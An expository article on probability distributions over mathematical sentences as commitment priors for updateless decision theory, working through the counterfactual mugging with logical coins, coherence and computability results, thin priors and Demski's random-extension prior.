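# Probability distributions over mathematical sentences as priors for updateless agents

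## Why an updateless agent needs probabilities for mathematics

Updateless decision theory is an account of rational choice that grew out of online discussions in 2009. An updateless agent finds the rule for acting that would have looked best by the probabilities it had before learning anything, then does what that rule prescribes for its current situation. Those original probabilities, which it never revises, are its commitment prior. On most other accounts, an agent revises its probabilities as evidence arrives and picks the act that looks best by the revised probabilities.

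Ordinary probability theory offers many candidates for this prior when the uncertainty is about the physical world. But it gives every provable mathematical statement probability 1 from the start, so an agent that learns a theorem has no earlier state of uncertainty to return to. Since about 2012, researchers have proposed several distributions over mathematical sentences that might serve as the prior, but they have not settled on one.

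### The counterfactual mugging

The usual test case is a bet from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the following version, which has smaller stakes. Omega, a perfect and truthful predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads and pays it $100 only if it would have handed over the $10.

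Suppose the coin has landed heads. Seen from there, paying is a plain loss of $10, and both causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories, advise refusal. Before the toss the bet looked different. Write p for the probability of the outcome on which Omega asks. An agent disposed to refuse gets nothing either way, while for an agent disposed to pay

expected gain = 100(1 − p) − 10p.

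At p = 1/2 that comes to $45. It reaches zero at p = 10/11, or about 0.91, and above that point the disposition to pay loses money on average. An updateless agent facing a fair coin therefore pays, even with the coin lying heads up in front of it. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, for an expected gain of $4,950.)

Nesov left open whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. One commenter answered with the reverse case, in which Omega tells you that it would have paid you, but it simulated you on the other outcome and you refused. You would then wish you had been the kind of person who pays. Another commenter proposed a second predictor, who rewards only those who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets this predictor with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 45(1 − q) and refusing is worth 100q, so the agent should pay only when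 q is below 9/29. This is a fair objection to the view that the mugging has a single correct answer. It is a weaker objection to updateless choice itself, which depends on the prior anyway.

### Choosing a policy by the prior

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe or compute. Updateless choice means adopting the policy s that maximises

E[u | the agent's policy is s],

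where u is utility and the expectation E comes from the prior. An ordinary agent would use the posterior instead, the distribution it gets by conditioning the prior on what it has seen.

Wei Dai's first version of the theory optimised only the response to the current observation. He changed it in 2010 because of coordination failures, which Demski and colleagues illustrate with two buttons. An agent chooses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second try, and chooses again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. If an agent optimises one response at a time and expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, whereas an agent that compares whole policies presses green twice. In the mugging, the agent has to act on only one observation, so it pays under both versions of the theory.

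Updateless choice is appealing largely because it is stable. An agent that updates, if it saw the mugging coming, would want to bind itself beforehand, for instance by contracting to forfeit a larger sum if it refused to pay Omega. Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent choosing among whole policies never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself, provided that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. This is because any self-modifying policy behaves outwardly like some policy without the modification, so the two score the same. They call the result "not very satisfying" because it concerns agents that can survey every policy at once.

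The theory originally lacked probabilities for mathematics. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for forming beliefs about what computations would output, and he listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The agent needs such beliefs even when the coin is physical. Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which Omega runs a prediction function on the agent's code, and the agent has to judge how likely that function is to return the answer the agent itself gives. Observing the coin doesn't help with this judgment, because it concerns the output of a computation.

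### A coin made of mathematics

An updateless agent cannot avoid needing probabilities for mathematics when the coin is a mathematical fact. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Such a fact, settled but not yet computed, is a logical coin. For the simplest case, let D be the sentence "the nth binary digit of π is 1", with n far beyond any digit the agent has worked out. Omega asks for $10 if D is true. If D is false, it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid the $10.

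The formula for the expected gain is unchanged, but p is now the prior probability of the mathematical sentence D. If the commitment prior gives D probability 1/2, the agent pays. If it gives D a probability above 10/11, the agent refuses. If the prior already contains the result of the computation, then p = 1 whenever Omega asks, so paying is worth −$10 and the agent always refuses.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 post, gives an argument against letting an agent update on mathematics while it stays updateless about everything else. Suppose an AI that cannot compute the digit must write a successor program that can. The successor will face the mugging with a logical coin, and its winnings go to the AI. The AI's only relevant choice is whether the successor pays when asked. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $100 if D is false and loses $10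 if D is true, and an AI that treats D as a fair coin accepts that bet. So if the AI's own later self is to act as the AI would have programmed it to act, it must pay even when it has a proof of D, and it must keep its old probabilities for mathematics permanently.

The post's author found this startling, since to the later self the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter replied that the right answer in this case seemed to be not to pay, because an ordinary observation tells an updateless agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a mathematical discovery changes what the collection contains. This reply treats the distinction between the two kinds of learning as basic. The argument from the successor program does not need it, because when the AI writes its successor, it does not know the digit and has to evaluate a bet on it.

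A separate dispute concerns what Omega computes when D is false. The agent could then never have verified that the digit is 1, so it is unclear what it "would have done" if it had. Nesov has Omega edit the agent's code, replacing the part that evaluates the digit with the opposite answer. One commenter objected that the result would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's own program, and asked how Omega would make the edit if the coin were the parity of the number 0. In a cleaner version, Omega runs the agent's unaltered program on the message "the digit is 1" and records the output. That output is definite whatever the digit is, although an agent that checks the digit when D is false will find that the message is false.

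### Sentences, theories and proofs

Explaining what a probability for D would be requires some logic. A sentence is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false once the meanings of its symbols are fixed, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. The last sentence of a proof is a theorem. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has infinitely many axioms because induction needs a separate axiom for every property that the language can express.

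PA can prove the result of any computation that halts, since a record of the steps can serve as a proof. So for each n, either D or its negation is a theorem. Other sentences, such as the one expressing PA's own consistency, have neither a proof nor a disproof in PA, assuming that PA is consistent. Either such a sentence or its negation can be added as a new axiom without contradiction. Repeating this until every sentence is settled gives a complete extension of PA, which is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and contains either each sentence or its negation. PA has infinitely many complete extensions.

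### Coherence and the measure over models

A probability assignment P gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses three axioms for coherence. Given a theory T whose axioms all receive probability 1, they are:

1. P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a sentence that is trivially true.
2. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
3. P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

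Here ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not", and two sentences are equivalent if T proves that they are. Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third axiom gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. The axioms also imply that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) if T proves that φ implies ψ, because φ ∧ ψ is then equivalent to φ. This gives P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ ∧ ¬φ), and the last term cannot be negative.

A model of T is a mathematical structure in which all of T's axioms hold. A theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman states that an assignment giving T's axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure over the models of T such that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states the same result with complete extensions in place of models. The two versions are equivalent because the sentences true in a model form a complete extension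 and every complete extension has a model.

The probabilities that sentences are true in a random model of T obey the axioms, because in each model every theorem of T is true and exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true. The converse uses a procedure that starts with a coherent P and goes through a list of all sentences, adding each sentence or its negation with the probability P gives it conditional on the choices already made. A combination that contradicts T has probability 0, so the procedure never selects one. In the limit it produces a complete extension of T, which contains φ with probability P(φ).

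Coherence rules out the uncertainty that the mugging requires. Every model of PA agrees about the nth binary digit of π, so a coherent P gives D either 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Coherence permits uncertainty only about sentences that PA cannot decide, so an agent with a coherent commitment prior over PA can be unsure whether PA is consistent but not what a given digit of π is.

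### Propositional coherence

A weaker condition, propositional coherence, does allow uncertainty about the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the usual axioms for sentences: probabilities are never negative, logical truths get 1, and the probabilities of logically incompatible sentences add. An assignment is propositionally coherent if it meets these axioms when "logical truth" and "incompatible" cover only what follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and every sentence not built from those words is treated as an unanalysed unit. Such an assignment must give "D or not D" probability 1, but it can give D any probability, including 1/2, because the meanings of those three words don't determine a digit of π.

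This freedom also permits probabilities that lead an agent into a guaranteed loss. Let D′ be the sentence "the nth binary digit of π is 0", written separately rather than as the negation of D. Only arithmetic rules out D and D′ both being true, so a propositionally coherent assignment may give each of them probability 0.9. Both probabilities are below the 10/11 threshold, so the agent would pay Omega whichever digit triggered the request. But it would also buy bets on both digits at 90 cents on the dollar, and only one of them can pay out. A usable prior must incorporate some arithmetic but not all of it, and this is one of several requirements that are hard to satisfy together.

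### Computable and approximable

An agent must also be able to compute its probabilities. A probability assignment is computable if some program, given any sentence and margin of error, halts and outputs a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. No assignment that is coherent over PA is computable. If one were, a program could separate PA's theorems from the sentences PA refutes by checking whether each sentence's probability is closer to 1 or 0, but logicians have proved that no program can separate them.

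Some coherent assignments are still approximable. This means, in the definition that *Inductive Coherence* uses, that there is a program M which takes a stage number k and a sentence φ and returns a fraction M_k(φ), with

lim M_k(φ) = P(φ) as k → ∞

for every φ. The guesses converge, but nobody can compute how far off a given guess still is. Logical inductors, which are computable sequences of prices for sentences, approximate a coherent limit in this sense while meeting stricter conditions along the way. Other coherent assignments are beyond even approximation, and Garrabrant and colleagues mention a published proposal that failed for this reason.

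Approximability alone does not determine what the agent should do about Omega. Take two programs that converge to the same coherent assignment, and suppose the nth digit is 1. Before either has run long enough to compute the digit, the first returns 0.5 for D and the second returns 0.95. An agent that takes its commitment prior from the first program pays the $10, while one that uses the second refuses. Both programs satisfy the definition because it constrains only the limit, not any particular early guess.

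## What the prior must do, and which demands conflict

Convergence in the limit does not determine what the agent does about Omega, so useful requirements have to apply to the distribution as it stands when the agent consults it. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* lists four such requirements for a "thin prior", which is computable and informative enough to choose policies by, but takes in no new mathematical facts as the agent computes it more precisely.

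The distribution is over worlds, and each world is an infinite string of bits that marks every sentence true or false. Benson-Tilsen suggests admitting only strings that respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This makes the distribution propositionally coherent, but it still includes many worlds that mark some false arithmetic sentences as true.

### Computing longer must add no facts

A program for a prior returns approximate probabilities, which get more accurate the longer it runs. Benson-Tilsen's first requirement is that running the program longer should only make these probabilities more precise. In his terms, a prior incorporates a logical fact when further computation makes it start penalising worlds in which that fact fails. Suppose a program returns 0.3, then 0.33, then 0.333 for D, the sentence "the nth binary digit of π is 1". It is approaching 1/3 and incorporates nothing.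 A program that returns 0.5 for a million stages while it works through the digits of π, and 1 from then on, has incorporated D.

An agent that relies on the second program is unstable. Being disposed to pay Omega is worth $45 according to the program's early output but −$10 according to its late output. If the agent rechooses its policy using the latest output, it will pay at first and refuse later. At the early stage, it would spend any amount below $45 on a device that forced its later self to hand over the $10.

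Benson-Tilsen traces the instability to a change in what the agent cares about. An agent that maximises expected utility trades losses in some worlds against gains in others, at rates set by its probabilities. While it assigns D probability 1/2, it will give up $10 in the worlds where D is true to gain $100 in the worlds where D is false. Once it assigns D probability 1, it gives no weight to the worlds where D is false, so no gain there can justify a loss. The agent then acts as if it had a different utility function, so before learning D it has a reason to constrain what it will do afterwards. A physical coin creates the same problem, but the agent can keep its old prior and let its policy respond to how the coin lands. With mathematics, the agent may discover facts just by computing its prior.

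Facts that are in the prior from the start do no harm. If the prior gives probability 1 to the true values of the first thousand digits of π, the agent will never pay Omega over one of those digits, but no earlier version of the agent would have wanted it to. Benson-Tilsen also considers a weaker standard, under which a prior is "updateless enough" if the resulting agent stays stable.

He compares the problem to one in ordinary probability theory, where the maximum-entropy distribution reflects the given information and adds none. A thin prior would do the same for the results of computations. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the "logical information" that the prior must avoid adding.

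### What the prior must still contain

It is easy to program a prior that never incorporates a fact, however long the program runs. One example treats every sentence not built from "and", "or" or "not" as a separate fair coin. This coin-flip prior is computable and propositionally coherent, but Benson-Tilsen's second and third requirements exclude it.

The second requirement is that the prior reflect the consequences of policies. In the mugging, the consequence that matters is the output of Omega's prediction program. Let q₁ be the prior probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and q₀ the probability that Omega predicts payment if the policy is to refuse. If p is the probability of D and the prediction does not depend on D, paying beats refusing when

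100(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) > 10p.

At p = 1/2, this means q₁ must exceed q₀ by more than 0.1. Under the coin-flip prior the two are equal, because the sentence about Omega's output is independent of the sentence about the agent's policy, so paying loses $5 on average. A prior can therefore treat the digit as a fair coin and still make refusal the better policy, because it doesn't link the agent's program to Omega's prediction of it.

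Third, the prior must let the agent learn from computations. Suppose someone offers the agent an even bet of $1 on the nth digit, and the agent has time to run a program that computes the digit. Let C be the sentence "the program outputs 1". If the prior treats C and D as independent, each with probability 1/2, then the policy of running the program and betting on its output wins half the time and has an expected value of $0. If the prior gives probability 1 to C and D having the same truth value, that policy is worth $1. A thin prior must link C to D in this way while still giving each a probability of 1/2. The agent can then use the digit without changing its prior, because its policy responds to the program's output as an observation.

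This makes conditional probabilities important. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the time needed to compute the prior probability of a finite list of computational results should be a reasonable function of the list's length. He also considers replacing the single prior with a rule that takes such a list o and returns a distribution P[o], the agent's best guess about a world in which the computations came out as listed. If the rule always satisfies

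P[o with ψ added](φ) = P[o](φ ∧ ψ) / P[o](ψ),

it amounts to conditioning one fixed prior. Causal accounts of what would have happened can violate this equation. On such an account, if someone forced a barometer's needle down, a storm would be no more likely, although seeing the needle fall does make a storm more likely. Rules of this kind are more general than priors, and it is an open question which of the two an updateless agent needs.

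Benson-Tilsen is not sure that the requirements define a mathematical problem. Judgements about counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as utilities are, in which case the choice of a good thin prior would be too. A commenter on the post agreed, but expected a solution to exist if the prior only had to avoid being actively bad.

### Thin priors and small priors

Fourth, the prior must be thin as well as small. A small prior is a finite belief state that the agent computes once. The agent uses it to decide which computations to run next, bases its later actions on those computations, and never consults the prior again. An example is the AI that must write its successor before it can compute the digit of π.

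Such an agent is probably stable because it consults the prior only once, though Benson-Tilsen thinks this stability is somewhat trivial. The drawback is that an observer can say very little about the agent's later behaviour, except that it looked best at one moment according to one belief state. With a thin prior, the observer could say at any later time which probabilities the agent was acting on. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that contained enough for the agent to learn from future computations, if people understood it well enough for AI alignment. His objection to small priors is mainly that they make the agent hard to analyse.

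*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant 2017) argues that logical updatelessness is hard to analyze partly because an agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable than the earlier self that chose its policy. In the usual toy models, an updateless agent knows all of mathematics from the start and only has to observe the physical world. It never becomes more capable, so it can choose a function from observations to actions that its later selves follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics cannot hold a policy that covers every result its later selves might compute, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to something it does not understand. Garrabrant classes this with the problem of designing an AI that is more powerful than its designer but still does what the designer wants.

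Garrabrant thinks a stable agent needs a single centre of control throughout its life. The centre must be simple enough for the earliest version of the agent to understand, and later, more powerful versions must keep optimising on its behalf. A thin prior is a natural candidate for this centre. But the early agent still has to judge programs it cannot understand, and keeping the prior fixed does not improve that judgement.

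### A prior certain of arithmetic leaves no coin

The most direct way to build in the consequences of policies is to make the prior coherent over PA. The prior then assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves about Omega's program and the agent's program, but unfortunately also to everything PA proves about π.

PA proves either D or ¬D. The sentence it proves is equivalent to the trivial truth ⊤, so the first two coherence axioms give that sentence probability 1, and the other gets 0. The same goes for every computation that halts, so a coherent prior over PA cannot assign any possible output of such a computation a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

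The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this difficulty for his own theory of personal probability. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Ian Hacking, Savage observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for that cost. An updateless agent would have a problem even if computation cost nothing, because it wants to judge the bet as it would have before computing the digit.

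A coherent prior can recover the coin only by doubting arithmetic itself. Let A be the conjunction of finitely many basic axioms about addition and multiplication, enough to carry out any computation that halts. Let P be coherent with respect to pure logic only, so that A may have any probability. If the nth digit is 1, then A implies D, so P(D) ≥ P(A). If the digit is 0, then A implies ¬D, so P(D) ≤ 1 − P(A). Either way, P(D) can be 1/2 only if P(A) is at most 1/2. Conditional on A, D still has probability 0 or 1, so the agent's apparent doubt about a computation is really doubt about which theory of arithmetic holds. The post *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* attributes the failure of its own construction to this confusion.

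### No program computes a prior that is coherent over PA

An agent with a coherent prior over PA would at least know the result of every computation that halts, and might not miss the coin. But no agent can compute such a prior. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this by showing that anyone who could compute the prior could compute a complete consistent extension of PA.

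Suppose that a program computes P, and that P is coherent over PA. List all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and build up a conjunction σ one sentence at a time, starting with σ₀ = ⊤, which has probability 1. At each step σₙ has positive probability, and by the third coherence axiom

P(σₙ) = P(σₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁) + P(σₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁).

At least one of the terms on the right must be positive. The program estimates both to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until one estimate is larger than its margin of error. That term must then be positive, so the program takes the corresponding conjunction as σₙ₊₁. The search always ends because estimates of a positive number eventually exceed the shrinking margin. The program never has to establish that the other term is zero, which no finite number of estimates could do.

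Let X be the set of sentences kept, which contains φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. X is consistent with PA. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many members of X, all of which appear in some σₙ, so PA would refute that σₙ and coherence would give it probability 0. But every σₙ has positive probability. X also contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the construction never keeps it. So X is a complete consistent extension of PA, and a program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to X by running the construction far enough.

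Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser ruled out such a set in the 1930s. Gödel's original theorem assumed slightly more than consistency, while Rosser's assumed only consistency. The difference matters here because X may contain false sentences, such as the one expressing that PA is inconsistent. If X existed, we could write a program e that runs the decision procedure for X on the sentence "e outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the sentence is in X and 0 if it is not. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) PA proves the correct statement of what e outputs, so X must contain it. But if X contains "e outputs 0", then e outputs 1, and if X does not contain it, then e outputs 0, so both cases lead to a contradiction.

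The theorem of Mercier and colleagues also rules out programs that only approach the probabilities from below, or only from above. Because P(φ) and P(¬φ) sum to 1, lower bounds that converge to P(¬φ) give upper bounds that converge to P(φ). Together with the lower bounds on P(φ), these would make P computable.

Approximation without an error bound remains possible, and Mercier and colleagues construct an example. They start with the theorems of PA and go through the list of sentences, adding each one unless the set built so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. No program can always tell that a sentence will never be refuted, but a program can assume that it won't be and revise its choices if it finds a refutation. This process gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. A weighted average of several versions, each starting with different extra sentences, gives intermediate probabilities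 to the sentences on which the versions disagree. Mercier and colleagues consider even these averages useless to a finite reasoner, because the error at each stage is unknown.

Convergence is a problem for an updateless agent. If a program approximates a coherent assignment over PA, its guesses for D must approach 0 or 1. If D is true, the guesses eventually rise above the mugging's threshold of 10/11 and stay there, and an agent that follows them stops paying. Any such program therefore violates Benson-Tilsen's first requirement. The agent must either stop the program at a chosen stage and use that output as its prior, or use a prior that does not converge to coherence over PA.

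Mercier and colleagues look for a middle ground between certainty of every theorem and complete ignorance of logic. One suggestion is to require only that P(B | A, A → B) = 1, so that an agent that learns A and A → B can conclude B. This requirement is too weak on its own for an updateless agent, because every propositionally coherent prior satisfies it whenever A and A → B have positive joint probability. That includes the coin-flip prior, which doesn't help the agent choose a policy.

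### Generalising from instances

There is another natural demand on a prior, and it makes the conflict with computability worse. An agent that has become sure of each instance of a general law should presumably be sure of the law. The Gaifman condition, named after the same logician, states this precisely:

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) as n → ∞.

Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent assignment over PA that meets this condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence about the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on the number of alternating quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). PA proves or refutes each claim about a particular finite computation, so those claims already have the right values. If a general claim is true, all its instances have probability 1, so the condition gives the claim probability 1. If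 it is false, some instance has probability 0, so the claim does too. Repeating this step extends the result to sentences with any number of alternations.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. A formula of arithmetic can define any assignment that a program approximates, so no assignment that meets the Gaifman condition is approximable. Every approximable coherent prior over PA therefore assigns probability 1 to each instance of some general law but less than 1 to the law itself. The consistency of PA is a possible example. For each number, PA proves that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction, yet the prior may assign probability less than 1 to the claim that no number does. An agent with such a prior could be reluctant to adopt policies that depend on general claims about what programs do, even where it has no doubt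 about any single case.

### Updating where the predictor updates

A prior that meets Benson-Tilsen's requirements may still be a poor guide, because the agent settles on it before doing much mathematics. To limit the damage, Demski and colleagues propose also requiring the agent to act as if it had updated on a piece of information wherever the predictor updates on it in its own counterfactual reasoning.

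They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging with evidence. Omega uses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some demonstration flips before the flip that counts. If θ is the chance of heads, then after k heads in a row the probability of another is

∫θᵏ⁺¹ dθ / ∫θᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(k + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In the first version of the problem, if the official flip lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same demonstration flips. The agent should then compare (k + 1)/(k + 2) with the threshold of 10/11. After eight heads in a row, the chance of heads is 9/10, paying is worth $1 on average, and the agent pays. After nine it is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten it is 11/12, paying loses about 83 cents, and the agent refuses. The agent has not revised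 its prior, because a policy can prescribe one response to eight heads and another to ten.

In the second version, Omega averages over all the evidence the agent might have seen. If the official flip lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total prior probability of the demonstrations after which the agent would have paid. Let e be one possible sequence of demonstration flips. Since the official flip has a prior probability of 1/2 of landing tails, a policy of paying after e adds 50P(e) to the expected winnings and costs 10P(e)P(heads | e). The net gain is

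P(e) × [50 − 10P(heads | e)],

which is at least 40P(e). The agent should therefore pay whatever it has seen, even after a hundred heads in a row. This depends on Omega using the prior probabilities of the demonstrations. If Omega weighted them by the coin's true bias, the expected winnings from paying after e would be 100P(e and tails), and the agent would again have to apply the 10/11 threshold to P(heads | e).

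Mathematical evidence can work in the same way. Suppose Omega's coin is the sentence "N is composite", where N is a particular number of about 100 digits with no obvious structure. Roughly 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so the agent initially gives the sentence a probability of about 0.996 and refuses to pay. If the agent then finds that N has no prime factor below a million, standard estimates lower the probability to about 0.89, and the agent should pay, provided that Omega holds the result of that search fixed. An agent with a thin prior can behave this way only if the prior's conditional probabilities reflect how prime factors are distributed.

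Diffractor's *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a simpler case. The agent gains $2 when a coin shows 1 if it would pay $1 on a 0, and it sees an auxiliary bit that matches the coin 75% of the time. If the predictor's counterfactual leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged, paying only when that bit is 1 earns $0.625 on average, compared with $0.50 for always paying. Diffractor generalises this by applying the usual proof that free information never lowers expected value to the choice of policies instead of acts. An agent should therefore update on everything that the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy.

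Demski and colleagues also state when an updateless agent will behave like an updating one. Let φ say what the agent does after observing o₁. For any set of observations o of which exactly one must occur,

E[u | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) E[u | φ, o].

If φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the observations and on the expected utility after observations other than o₁, only the term for o₁ matters, and the agent does what it would have done after updating on o₁. In the mugging, what the agent does on heads changes what it receives on tails, so the two ways of choosing lead to different actions. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to get the same result for mathematical uncertainty, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation. An agent that thinks for longer changes many of its probabilities at once, and no list of the sentences it has learned captures the whole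 change.

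## Extending a theory with random sentences or random programs

Mercier and colleagues build an approximable prior by taking the sentences in a fixed order. This prior gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and they point out that conditioning such a prior accomplishes nothing. Conditioning on a sentence of probability 1 leaves the prior unchanged, and conditioning on a sentence of probability 0 is undefined.

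In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), the earliest of the recent proposals, Demski instead builds a theory by drawing sentences at random and skipping any that contradict those already in it. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Such a distribution is a random-extension prior.

### The sampling process

The process needs a positive weight μ(φ) for every sentence φ. The weights add up to 1 and fall as sentences get longer. Demski gets them from a random grammar, which builds a sentence by choosing each piece with a fixed probability. To number a variable or a predicate, for example, the grammar picks each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11, so every extra digit makes the sentence 11 times less likely.

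The process then runs as follows:

1. Start with a base theory T, which may be PA or may be empty.
2. Draw a sentence φ with probability μ(φ).
3. If φ contradicts T together with the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue for ever.

An example shows how the weights turn into probabilities. Suppose A and B are unrelated claims and the process can draw only four sentences: A with weight 0.4, and ¬A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) with weight 0.2 each. The table groups the outcomes by the first sentence drawn.

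| First sentence | Chance | A ∧ B | A ∧ ¬B | ¬A ∧ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ¬A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ¬(A ∧ B) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If A comes first, the process discards ¬A whenever it draws it, and B and ¬(A ∧ B) are equally likely to come next, so the 0.4 splits evenly between them. If B comes first, A has weight 0.4. The other two sentences also have a total weight of 0.4, and either of them makes A false. The last row works the same way. In total, A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.7.

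The fourth combination, in which A and B are both false, has probability 0. B can be false only if the process keeps both A and ¬(A ∧ B), and then A is true. No logical principle favours this result. If the list were A, ¬A, B and ¬B with equal weights, each of the four combinations would have probability 1/4. Demski's grammar gives every sentence some weight, so every consistent combination has positive probability, but the probabilities still depend on the grammar.

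### Coherence and approximation

The random-extension prior is coherent because the process produces a complete, consistent extension of T with probability 1, and probabilities that come from a random extension of this kind are always coherent. The kept sentences are consistent with T because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the process would have discarded the last of these. The extension is complete because the process eventually keeps either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. If φ always remains consistent with T and the kept sentences, the process will eventually draw φ and keep it. Otherwise, T and the kept sentences at some point imply ¬φ, so ¬φ will remain consistent with them and the process will eventually draw and keep ¬φ.

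The prior also gives positive probability to every sentence that is consistent with T. The first draw is φ with probability μ(φ), so

P(φ) ≥ μ(φ).

Applying the same bound to ¬φ shows that P(φ) is below 1 unless T proves φ. An agent with this prior therefore assigns every sentence undecidable in T a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and it can condition on any new axiom consistent with T.

This lower bound implies that the prior is not computable, even when the base theory T is empty. If a program could compute P(φ) to within μ(φ)/3 for every sentence φ, we could use its output to tell whether P(φ) is zero or at least μ(φ), and therefore whether φ is consistent with T. But consistency with T is undecidable, both when T is PA and when T is pure logic.

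Approximation is possible because every contradiction has a finite proof. Demski's procedure estimates P(φ), the probability of a sentence φ, by building many random theories, each up to the point where it contains φ or ¬φ. For each sentence it draws, it spends a time t looking for a contradiction and drops the sentence if it finds one. It then adds one to the count of theories with φ or to the count of theories with ¬φ, increases t, and starts a new theory. Both counts start at 1, so the estimate for any sentence is 1/2 before sampling begins. Early samples may contain contradictions that the search missed, but as t grows, the share of such samples falls towards zero and the proportion of theories containing φ converges to P(φ).

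### Learning general laws

Demski designed his prior for learning and did not have updateless agents in mind. He modeled it on algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction in which a universal machine (one that can run any program) runs random bits as its program. Strings that short programs print therefore get the most probability.

That distribution can be applied directly to mathematics by numbering the sentences and letting the nth bit of a string mark the nth sentence true or false. However, it ignores what the bits stand for, so even after updating on φ it would still give ¬φ some probability. Another difficulty is that a program that prints its bits in sequence has to settle sentence 40 before sentence 41, whereas a search for proofs may settle 41 first. Demski therefore compared his prior with distributions over programs that may fill in the bits in any order. He conjectured that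 his prior learns as well as a distribution that discards any program that contradicts itself, up to a constant factor in the amount of evidence needed.

Evidence for a general law accumulates in a simple way. If the law says that ψ(x) holds for all x, then after the agent has checked the instances up to n,

P(law | ψ(0) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) = P(law) / P(ψ(0) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)).

The numerator is fixed, and it is positive if the law is consistent with T. The denominator never increases as instances are added, so each new instance either raises the probability of the law or leaves it unchanged. Demski concedes that this probability need not rise to 1. Every approximable coherent prior over PA has this limitation for some laws.

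### Learning from percentages

Statistical information is harder for the prior to handle. In December 2013, participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, tried to list what a good prior over mathematics should do. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* records four properties. They apply to a mathematician who considers only a finite set of sentences and whose beliefs respect only the proofs that can be written with those sentences.

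- The prior should be computable, and conditioning on a new axiom should be quick to approximate.
- As the set of sentences grows, the prior should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the sentences arrive.
- Any sentence of length ℓ that coherence does not rule out should have probability at least 2^(−ℓ).
- If the mathematician learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true, each sentence on the list should get a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

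Hahn judged that Demski's prior met the requirements about growth and minimum probability. It was also computable with a finite set of sentences, though apparently not quickly. But it failed the requirement about percentages, as Paul Christiano, another participant, had noticed.

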